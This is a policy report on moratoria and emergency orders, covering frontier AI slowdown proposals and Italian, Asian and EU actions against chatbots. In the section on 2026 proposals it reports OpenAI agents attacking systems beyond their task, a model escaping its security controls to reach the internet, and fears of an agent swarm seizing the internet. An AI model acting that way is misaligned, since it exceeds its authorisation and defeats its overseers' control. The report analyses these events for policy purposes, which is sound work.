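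The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The panel that rejected several national bans in 2006 also found that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay". It did not decide whether the genetically modified crops were safe. The moratorium had ended before the panel ruled. New labelling and tracing rules applied from April 2004, and the Commission approved a type of sweet corn for import the next month. Growing genetically modified crops is still rare in the EU, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban it on their own territory.

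| Moratorium | Who could enforce it | What stopped | Evidence sought | Condition for lifting | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody; funders supported it | Two types of experiment | Hazards and ways to contain them | Better evaluation or containment | Graded safety rules after seven months |
| Virus research, 2014 | Federal funders | New funding for work on three groups of viruses | Study of risks and benefits | A new policy on funding | New review process after three years |
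| Virus research, 2025 | Federal funders | Federally funded work on any dangerous agent | None specified in detail | A new policy within 120 days | Policy missed its deadline |
| Neonicotinoids, 2013 | EU and national authorities | Most uses on crops that attract bees | Studies of exposure and harm | Review of new evidence | Ban on outdoor use after five years |
| Swiss crops, 2005 | Federal government | Commercial growing | National research programme | An end date only | Five extensions, now to 2030 |
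| EU crops, 1998 | Governments blocking approvals | New approvals | None | Unofficially, new labelling rules | Approvals resumed in 2004 |

### How much six cases can prove

The table covers too few cases to show which features make a halt end well. Suppose three of the six halts had ended well, and only those three shared some feature, such as a written condition for lifting. If the feature made no difference, chance would still produce a perfect match one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three cases out of six. Someone who tried five unrelated features would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one perfect match. The real record is messier, and judging which halts ended well is a matter of opinion.

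Researchers also study mainly the famous cases. Writers return to Asilomar because it was dramatic and scientists like the story, and Switzerland's ban is well known partly because it has lasted so long. Nobody keeps a list of calls for a moratorium that went unanswered, or of small halts that officials quietly lifted after a few months, so the proportion that succeed is unknown.

A case history can still show how something happened, though not how many people or bees would have suffered without a halt. The documents establish that the 2014 definition covered research officials had not meant to stop, and that the Swiss government received its evidence and extended the ban anyway.

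### Halts on AI products

AI moratoria have taken several forms besides orders that block a single product. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on dark-skinned women. In a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, Amazon's software got the sex of such women wrong 31% of the time but made almost no errors on light-skinned men.

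On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police forces from using its facial recognition service for one year. It said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice. The company had made the end of its pause depend on Congress. It also did not commit to any research that might have justified lifting the halt sooner, such as an independent test of the software on police photographs.

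These halts protected people less than they appeared to. Police forces could still buy facial recognition software from other companies, including Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but let its police use it again in 2022 to investigate violent crime.

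In November 2025 consumer advocates found that an AI teddy bear would discuss sexual topics and tell children where to find knives. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales and resumed them within a couple of weeks, after what it described as a safety review. In January 2026 the California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots in the state, to give regulators time to write safety rules. The ban would apply to all suppliers and end on 1 January 2031 whether or not the rules existed. The fixed end date would avoid repeated extensions like Switzerland's, but children would lose the protection if regulators were late.

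Schools can enforce a halt more easily, at least in the classroom. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Students can still use chatbots at home, so these halts affect only part of their use. If New York releases the data, researchers could treat its cut-off as a natural experiment, comparing students in the last year of middle school with those in the first year of high school, before and after the ban.

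### The six-month letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it. The signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to step in if the companies would not pause.

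No laboratory announced a pause in response to the 2023 letter. Google and Anthropic released new models that year, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, started an AI company. Like Berg's letter, the 2023 letter had no legal force, but Berg's signatories were halting their own experiments. Most of the 2023 signatories did not train large models, and those who did had no way to check whether their competitors had stopped. The limit was also vague, since the letter did not define how to measure a system's power before it was trained.

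Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave another reason for rejecting the idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. This agrees with the models of pauses discussed earlier, in which the value of a halt depends on how productive safety work is. His argument answers only part of the letter, though, because companies could have drafted rules for outside audits in 2023, and Amodei was still proposing such rules in 2026.

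### The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on missile treaties. It said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the proposal was genuine. The next month 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

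Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposes limits on the rate of AI progress rather than a halt. Each company would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government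 to mediate or permit such talks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). According to the same article, EU law has required testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models since August 2025. The new part of Amodei's proposal is a limit on how fast companies may improve their models, which those duties do not include.

On the day Amodei published, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after one of them got past its security controls and reached the internet without permission. At the end of September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six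 AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Anthropic went further on 30 November, postponing pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) of its next model from November until at least January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making later models more capable, though its CEO, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

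Suppose a new generation of AI models takes six months to build, and work on the next one cannot start until a waiting period ends. A 14-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by about 8%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by about half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait.

Anthropic can point to some use of the time. It says it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and that it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes does not show how serious the problems were.

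### Perplexity as a limit

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

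Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, attributes the idea to Jakub Pachocki, who had published it a week earlier. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models score lower, so a limit would set a minimum score. Companies would agree not to train a model that scored below it until they could show that they could still monitor and understand what such models do.

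Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it describes a model after pretraining and misses the next stage, reinforcement learning. That stage teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems by rewarding good results. Companies that had reached the limit in pretraining could therefore keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

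*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Vladimir Ivanov, estimates how large that loophole might be. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not apply, particularly once a limit gives companies a reason to concentrate on improving their models in other ways.

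Perplexity is what drug regulators would call a surrogate measure, and it could fail in the same way as theirs. A company could stay within the limit while the outcome that matters, people's ability to control its models, got worse. This is less of a problem if perplexity is one of several measurements, as Pachocki presented it.

### The proposals against the five points

| | Anthropic's delays | OpenAI's proposed limits |
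|---|---|---|
| Who could enforce it | Anthropic alone | Nobody named |
| What stops | Pretraining of the next model for at least six weeks; research use of a new model for 14 days | Development past an agreed level of capability |
| Evidence sought | Progress on security and alignment | Proof of adequate safeguards |
| Condition for lifting | Anthropic's satisfaction with that progress | Safeguards that match the next level |
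| How it ends | A decision due in January 2027 | No limit exists yet |

Both proposals answer the question about evidence better than the 2023 letter did, but they are weakest on enforcement. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic can lift its own delay whenever it chooses, though its evaluators may publish their findings, so outsiders could at least learn if it had resumed too soon.

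The biologists of 1974 kept to their moratorium without enforcement, but they lost little by waiting except time and some scientific priority. AI companies have investors and far more money at stake. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore asks Congress for a law that would include speed limits on the use of AI to improve itself. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), he wants the law to be a minimum that states may exceed.

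David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, opposes such a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval system. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he describes the fears as "becoming a panic". Sacks is right that a worried company can slow down without permission, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. But a company that slows alone falls behind one that doesn't, and liability works only if the harm can be traced to a company that can pay for it. A swarm that disabled much of the internet could do more damage than any company could cover.

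Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. The leading company has an obvious interest in a pause that keeps everyone in place. That interest doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason for a government, rather than the companies, to set the limits and decide when to lift them.

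Trump objects that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, as Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes. The recombinant DNA pause did not face this problem, because researchers abroad observed it too. Amodei shares some of the concern. He considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking an agreement with China, and says the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Without an agreement with China, the size of that lead limits how long any American slowdown could last.

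## Emergency orders against AI products, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several governments have forced companies to withdraw or restrict particular AI products, whereas no authority ordered the slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI, which those companies can end whenever they choose. The governments mostly used laws written for other purposes, such as data protection and export control, because few binding AI rules applied yet. Some orders came within days and left companies little chance to reply first.

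### Italy's power to stop data processing

Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets a national data protection authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can hardly run without processing its users' data, so such an order works much like a block on the product.

Italy's authority, the Garante, can use this power quickly. Its four board members normally decide together, but the president may act alone if a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). The board must ratify the order within 30 days, or the order loses effect from the day the president issued it.

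Ratification is a check by the same body, and a ratified order has no end date. The GDPR is stricter in cross-border cases, where the authority in the country of a company's main EU base takes the lead, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Under Article 66, another country's authority can still step in urgently, but its measures last at most three months. The Garante's orders against the chatbots Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not rely on Article 66, so this limit did not apply to them.

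### Replika

Replika is a chatbot from the American company Luka that users can set up as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In early 2023, journalists who tested it reported that it gave sexual replies to children. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, found that Luka asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and that the chatbot kept talking to users who said they were underage. On 2 February its president ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked access from Italy.

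Luka asked the Garante to lift the order on 31 March and again on 26 April. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), it heard Luka on 31 May and agreed on 22 June to suspend the order on six conditions. By then the block had lasted 140 days. Luka had to show users a new privacy policy, ask their age, and stop children it had refused from entering a different birth date. It also had to give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, plan a system to keep under-18s out, and let users report inappropriate replies. Luka said on 14 July that it had met all six conditions.

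The conditions did not solve the main problem, Replika's weak age checks. In May 2025 the Garante (2025) announced a €5 million fine for the original breaches and said the checks were still deficient in several respects. Luka appealed.

Adults who relied on the product also suffered. In February 2023 Luka stopped Replika's erotic conversations worldwide, and some long-standing users said they had lost a partner. Luka later restored the conversations for people who had been using the app on 1 February. It is unclear how much the Italian order influenced the decision to stop them, but a regulator that blocks a companion chatbot should expect its sudden absence to hurt some users.

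### ChatGPT's 29 days

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some payment details. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users and offering to cooperate.

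This time the conditions came much sooner. The board met OpenAI's executives by video on 5 April, ratified the order on 8 April and issued nine conditions on 11 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gave a deadline for each. By 30 April OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trained its models on their data, and show it to Italian users before they signed up or returned;
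- let people object to that use, and correct or delete false information about themselves;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- ask Italian users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18.

OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May. It had to start carrying out the plan by the end of September.

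ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes a new page on the personal data OpenAI used for training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that every European user could fill in a form to keep their conversations out of training. Italy's order therefore changed the product for people in countries that had not blocked it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. The order probably at least sped them up, since ChatGPT had been available for four months without them.

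The Garante had less success with the two conditions that fell due after the service returned. It later accused OpenAI of failing to run the information campaign, an accusation OpenAI disputed in court. The FDA similarly has less leverage after it converts a conditional drug approval to a full one. The Garante could have kept some leverage by reopening the service in stages, for example by admitting new users only after OpenAI had submitted the age verification plan.

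### What the block cost

The block gave economists a natural experiment, because ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

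A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it, and found no significant overall effect on output.

On an average day, about 23% of the users did some productive work on the site. The estimated effect of the block on the Italians' share was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. Any average fall in the chance of being active was therefore probably less than 4% of the original level. The two papers measure output differently, but this result is hard to reconcile with a halving of output.

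The effects also varied with experience. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. This is probably because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers in 2023 and beginners were slow to notice them. Experienced programmers did slightly worse at routine work, such as resolving reported bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, which raises the risk of false findings, a problem Heath and colleagues identified in the studies of the short-selling trial. After they corrected for this, the improvement in beginners' code quality remained statistically significant.

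The study covers only four days, just before Easter, and only public code. Programmers could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, and after the block Italians searched much more for software that disguises a user's location. A similar block today would probably disrupt programming more, because AI now does much more of it.

Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor at Washington University in St. Louis, and his colleagues found that shares of Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less during the block than shares of companies with less exposure. Losing a tool for a month can't explain a difference that large. Even a company that lost a whole month's profit would lose a twelfth of its annual earnings, which is less than 1% of its value if its shares trade at 12 times earnings. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, or the exposed companies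 may have had other problems that month.

In WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu complains that the Garante acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials". Consulting for months would defeat the purpose of an emergency order, but the Garante could have asked Italian businesses about the costs while it negotiated with OpenAI. Neither study measured what Italians gained from the block. Nobody counted how many children the age question turned away or how many people used the new forms, so researchers have estimates of the block's cost but almost none of its benefit.

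### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024, nineteen months after the block, and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other violations, that OpenAI had not established a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT and had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante. OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, the court annulled the whole decision.

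The Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case against OpenAI. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. When the Irish data protection authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, that authority became the lead authority under the one-stop shop. The Garante had referred the continuing breaches to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. The judge found no legal basis for that division and held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case, because it had not yet issued a final decision.

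The judgment did not concern the 2023 block, and the judge listed urgent measures under Article 66 among the exceptions to the one-stop shop. The authority has since removed the annulled decision from its website and describes the removal as temporary.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to OpenAI's original breaches. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take them up. *Establish, Then Escape?* questions whether it can, because OpenAI committed them before it had any Irish base. If it cannot, a company can escape penalties for a launch by opening an EU office before the authorities finish their work. Luka might try a similar argument, since it told the Garante in May 2023 that its only EU base was in the Netherlands.

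For OpenAI, the interim order has so far changed more than the final decision has. That gives authorities an incentive to rely on urgent orders. Courts may never review these orders, because a company that complies quickly and wants its service back has little reason to sue.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the download charts in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two Chinese companies that run it what data they collected, and gave them 20 days to answer. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. In ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025), the Garante's president said he did not know whether his authority had caused the disappearance.

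The companies also replied on 29 January, saying they had removed the app, had no plans to enter the Italian market and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January, 18 days before the original deadline, the board banned them from processing Italians' data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the website still worked for people who had already registered. The privacy policy was only in English and did not give a proper legal basis for each use of data. The companies stored the data in China and had not appointed a representative in the EU.

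Waiting the full 20 days might have gained little, since the companies had already denied that the law applied to them. But the haste shows in the order, which dates the privacy policy 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued. The board also called the ban "definitive" while saying that its investigation was unfinished. Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* explains that the ban lasts until the companies clarify and fix the problems. It was still in place in March 2026, fourteen months after it was imposed.

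The ban may not have kept DeepSeek entirely out of Italy. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the market, but in June 2025 the Italian competition authority, a different body from the one that issued the ban, began investigating DeepSeek for failing to warn users that its answers could be false. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination' risks* (2026). One commitment was to launch an Italian version of the chatbot, as SCMP's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports. The competition authority would have had little reason to negotiate better warnings if Italians could not use the service.

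### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes people in underwear or swimwear and does not show how many had consented, but even a small fraction of the total would mean many victims.

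On 9 January 2026 X limited most image requests to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, both under existing rules on online content. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the changes found that it still produced sexualised pictures in most of their attempts, even when they told it the person had not consented.

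Authorities with more elaborate procedures investigated instead of blocking. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and warned that it could order interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. A credible threat of this kind can protect people even without an order.

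The EU also wrote a permanent ban on nudification. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, and lawmakers added the ban during the negotiations. The final text's recitals cite an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". Companies may not market a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not market a general system that foreseeably and repeatably makes such material, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Businesses and others who use AI in their work may not use any system for that purpose either, but the Act does not cover people's purely personal use.

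Grok would fall into the second situation, so an inspector would have to decide whether xAI's safeguards were adequate. The recitals list possible measures, such as filtering training data, refusing requests and detecting abuse. Adequacy depends on the state of the art, so a filter that is good enough now may not be in two years. The recitals also protect medical images, cartoons and clothing try-on tools where the person agrees or no intimate parts are visible. It would have been hard to be this precise in an emergency order written in two days.

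| Step | Date | Time since the images began to spread |
|---|---|---|
| First national block | 10 January 2026 | About two weeks |
| X announces limits on editing real people | 14 January | Under three weeks |
| EU signs the ban into law | 8 July | About six months |
| EU ban applies | 2 December | About eleven months |

Eleven months is quick for the EU, which proposed the AI Act in 2021 and will not apply its hiring rules until the end of 2027. Lawmakers saved time by adding the ban to a bill that was already moving. But DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, appeared in June 2019, more than seven years before the ban took effect. Lawmakers also left more than four months between the Omnibus's entry into force and the start of the ban. Companies needed some of that time to build filters into general systems, but lawmakers could have immediately banned apps that exist only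 to undress people, whose makers needed no time to adapt.

### The American orders of June 2026

The United States had no federal law on frontier models to enforce in 2026, so the government used other powers. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

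A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will hesitate to decline a voluntary test. The framework therefore has much of the force of a legal duty but none of the limits that Congress would normally attach to one, such as a standard for refusing a release, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Export-control law makes this worse because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and from ordinary judicial review. In court, a company can mainly argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

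There is a serious case for the government. Officials cannot undo what people have learned or done with a model once it is public, so the option-value argument supports a short delay. Congress had passed no law, and a government that believed a model was dangerous could not wait for one. Export controls were available immediately, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. Officials may also have good reasons to keep some tests secret, because companies could otherwise train models to pass them and attackers could learn where a model is weak.

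That argument justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the rules. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework five months after the executive order. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike or whether the June withdrawal made anyone safer. A government could answer both questions without revealing its tests if it published who decides, which dangers justify a delay, and how long the delay may last.

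### The EU AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. It can demand documents and test a model directly, with access to its source code if necessary. It can ask a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

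The Office may begin with a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Independent scientists on an official panel can alert the Office to a model that poses an EU-wide risk, so the Office does not have to rely on press reports as the Garante did with Replika.

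These arrangements also avoid the dispute that ended the Italian fine. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a company can't change its supervisor by opening an office in another member state. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, which DeepSeek had not done under the GDPR.

The AI Act's procedure is likely to be slower than Italy's. The president of the Garante can stop a model overnight and seek approval afterwards, but the AI Act gives no single official that power. Models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. In an emergency during the next few months, a national authority may be able to act first under an older law.

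### Speed and due process

The national blocks differed most in how long they lasted, and the conditions for lifting them account for much of the difference.

| Block | Legal power | Conditions for lifting | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | GDPR, president's urgent order | Six, set after 140 days | 140 days until conditional suspension |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | GDPR, president's urgent order | Nine with deadlines, set after 12 days | 29 days |
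| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | GDPR, board's urgent order | Clarify and fix the breaches found | Still in force after 14 months |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Rules on online content | Safeguards against sexualised images | 12 days |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on online content | Written promises from X | 22 days |

OpenAI had a list of required changes with deadlines, whereas Luka waited almost five months for one. The company's attitude also mattered, because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy and DeepSeek denied that it had ever operated there. Shorter blocks are not necessarily better, since Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok because of safeguards that did not work well.

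An authority can act quickly and still hear the company soon afterwards. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. Emergency orders against AI products could follow the same principle. An order would take effect at once and lapse after two weeks unless the authority had heard the company and published the conditions for lifting it. Even a renewed order would end after three months, as under Article 66, unless the authority had issued a reasoned decision that the company could challenge in court.

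Going to a judge first can be just as quick. In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. In June 2024 Meta agreed, after talks with the authority but without an order, to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

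The Irish cases concerned people's data, and a company that stops using new data loses only time. A judge would probably need to move faster against a product that is producing abusive images of children, because each day of delay harms more victims in ways no later ruling can undo. An immediate order is easiest to defend for such harm, and much harder to defend for a missing privacy notice, which was part of the Garante's case against all three chatbots.

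## Compliance studies: interim guidance and voluntary codes

Most AI products have never faced an emergency order, because issuing one requires a legal power and an official willing to use it. Their users have depended instead on official advice and companies' voluntary promises. Neither has legal force of its own, but both can change what companies do.

### How advice becomes compulsory

Companies have more reason to follow guidance when someone with power over them adopts it. An inspector who can mark a bank down for poor risk management will probably ask why the bank ignored official advice. In a negligence case, the court decides whether a company took reasonable care, and the injured person's lawyer can offer published guidance as evidence of what careful companies do.

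Buyers can write guidance into their contracts. Since the end of 2017 the US defence department has required contractors that handle sensitive information to follow cybersecurity guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Legislators can also give companies a legal reason to follow guidance. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives some companies a defence in court if they substantially followed NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

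Guidance therefore appeals to regulators who need to act quickly. A US agency that writes a binding rule must normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them, which can take years. It can issue guidance much faster and revise it as the evidence changes. If the guidance works like a rule, companies can fairly complain that the agency made a rule without consulting anyone, but the courts may refuse to hear the complaint.

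### PFAS in drinking water

PFAS are synthetic chemicals used in products such as nonstick coatings and firefighting foam, and they persist in the environment and the human body. In the United States, EPA can publish a health advisory for a PFAS chemical that it does not yet regulate in drinking water. The advisory gives a concentration at or below which EPA expects no harm. According to Hunton's *EPA Issues Near Zero Drinking Water Health Advisories for Certain PFAS*, EPA issues an interim advisory if it has not finished assessing a chemical's health effects but thinks officials urgently need the information.

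In June 2022, EPA cut its recommended drinking water levels for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known PFAS, by a factor of thousands while its science advisers were still reviewing the analysis. EPA's *Lifetime Drinking Water Health Advisories for Four Perfluoroalkyl Substances* (2022) cites studies linking the two chemicals to weaker vaccine responses in children, lower birth weight and cancer. The table gives the levels in parts per trillion.

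| Chemical | 2016 advisory | 2022 advisory | 2024 binding limit | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | 70 | 0.004 (interim) | 4 | Keep the limit; allow up to two more years |
| PFOS | 70 | 0.02 (interim) | 4 | Keep the limit; allow up to two more years |
| GenX chemicals | None | 10 | 10 | Remove |
| PFBS | None | 2,000 | Only in mixtures | Remove |
| PFHxS and PFNA | None | None | 10 each | Remove |

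Water utilities could not show that their water met the interim advisory level for PFOA. Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026) notes that EPA considered 4 parts per trillion the lowest level that laboratories could reliably measure, a thousand times the advisory level.

An interim advisory has to help people decide what to do as well as estimate the danger. The 2022 figures may have been a better estimate, but the cruder 2016 level had been more useful for making decisions. In 2018, tests in Parchment, a small town in Michigan, found roughly twenty times that level in the tap water. Officials told residents to stop drinking it and connected the town to a neighbouring city's supply within weeks.

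EPA decided to regulate PFOA and PFOS in March 2021, before it issued the interim advisories, so the advisories did not start the process that produced the binding limits of April 2024. The link between advisory and limit is closer for GenX chemicals, because EPA kept the advisory level of 10 parts per trillion as the legal limit.

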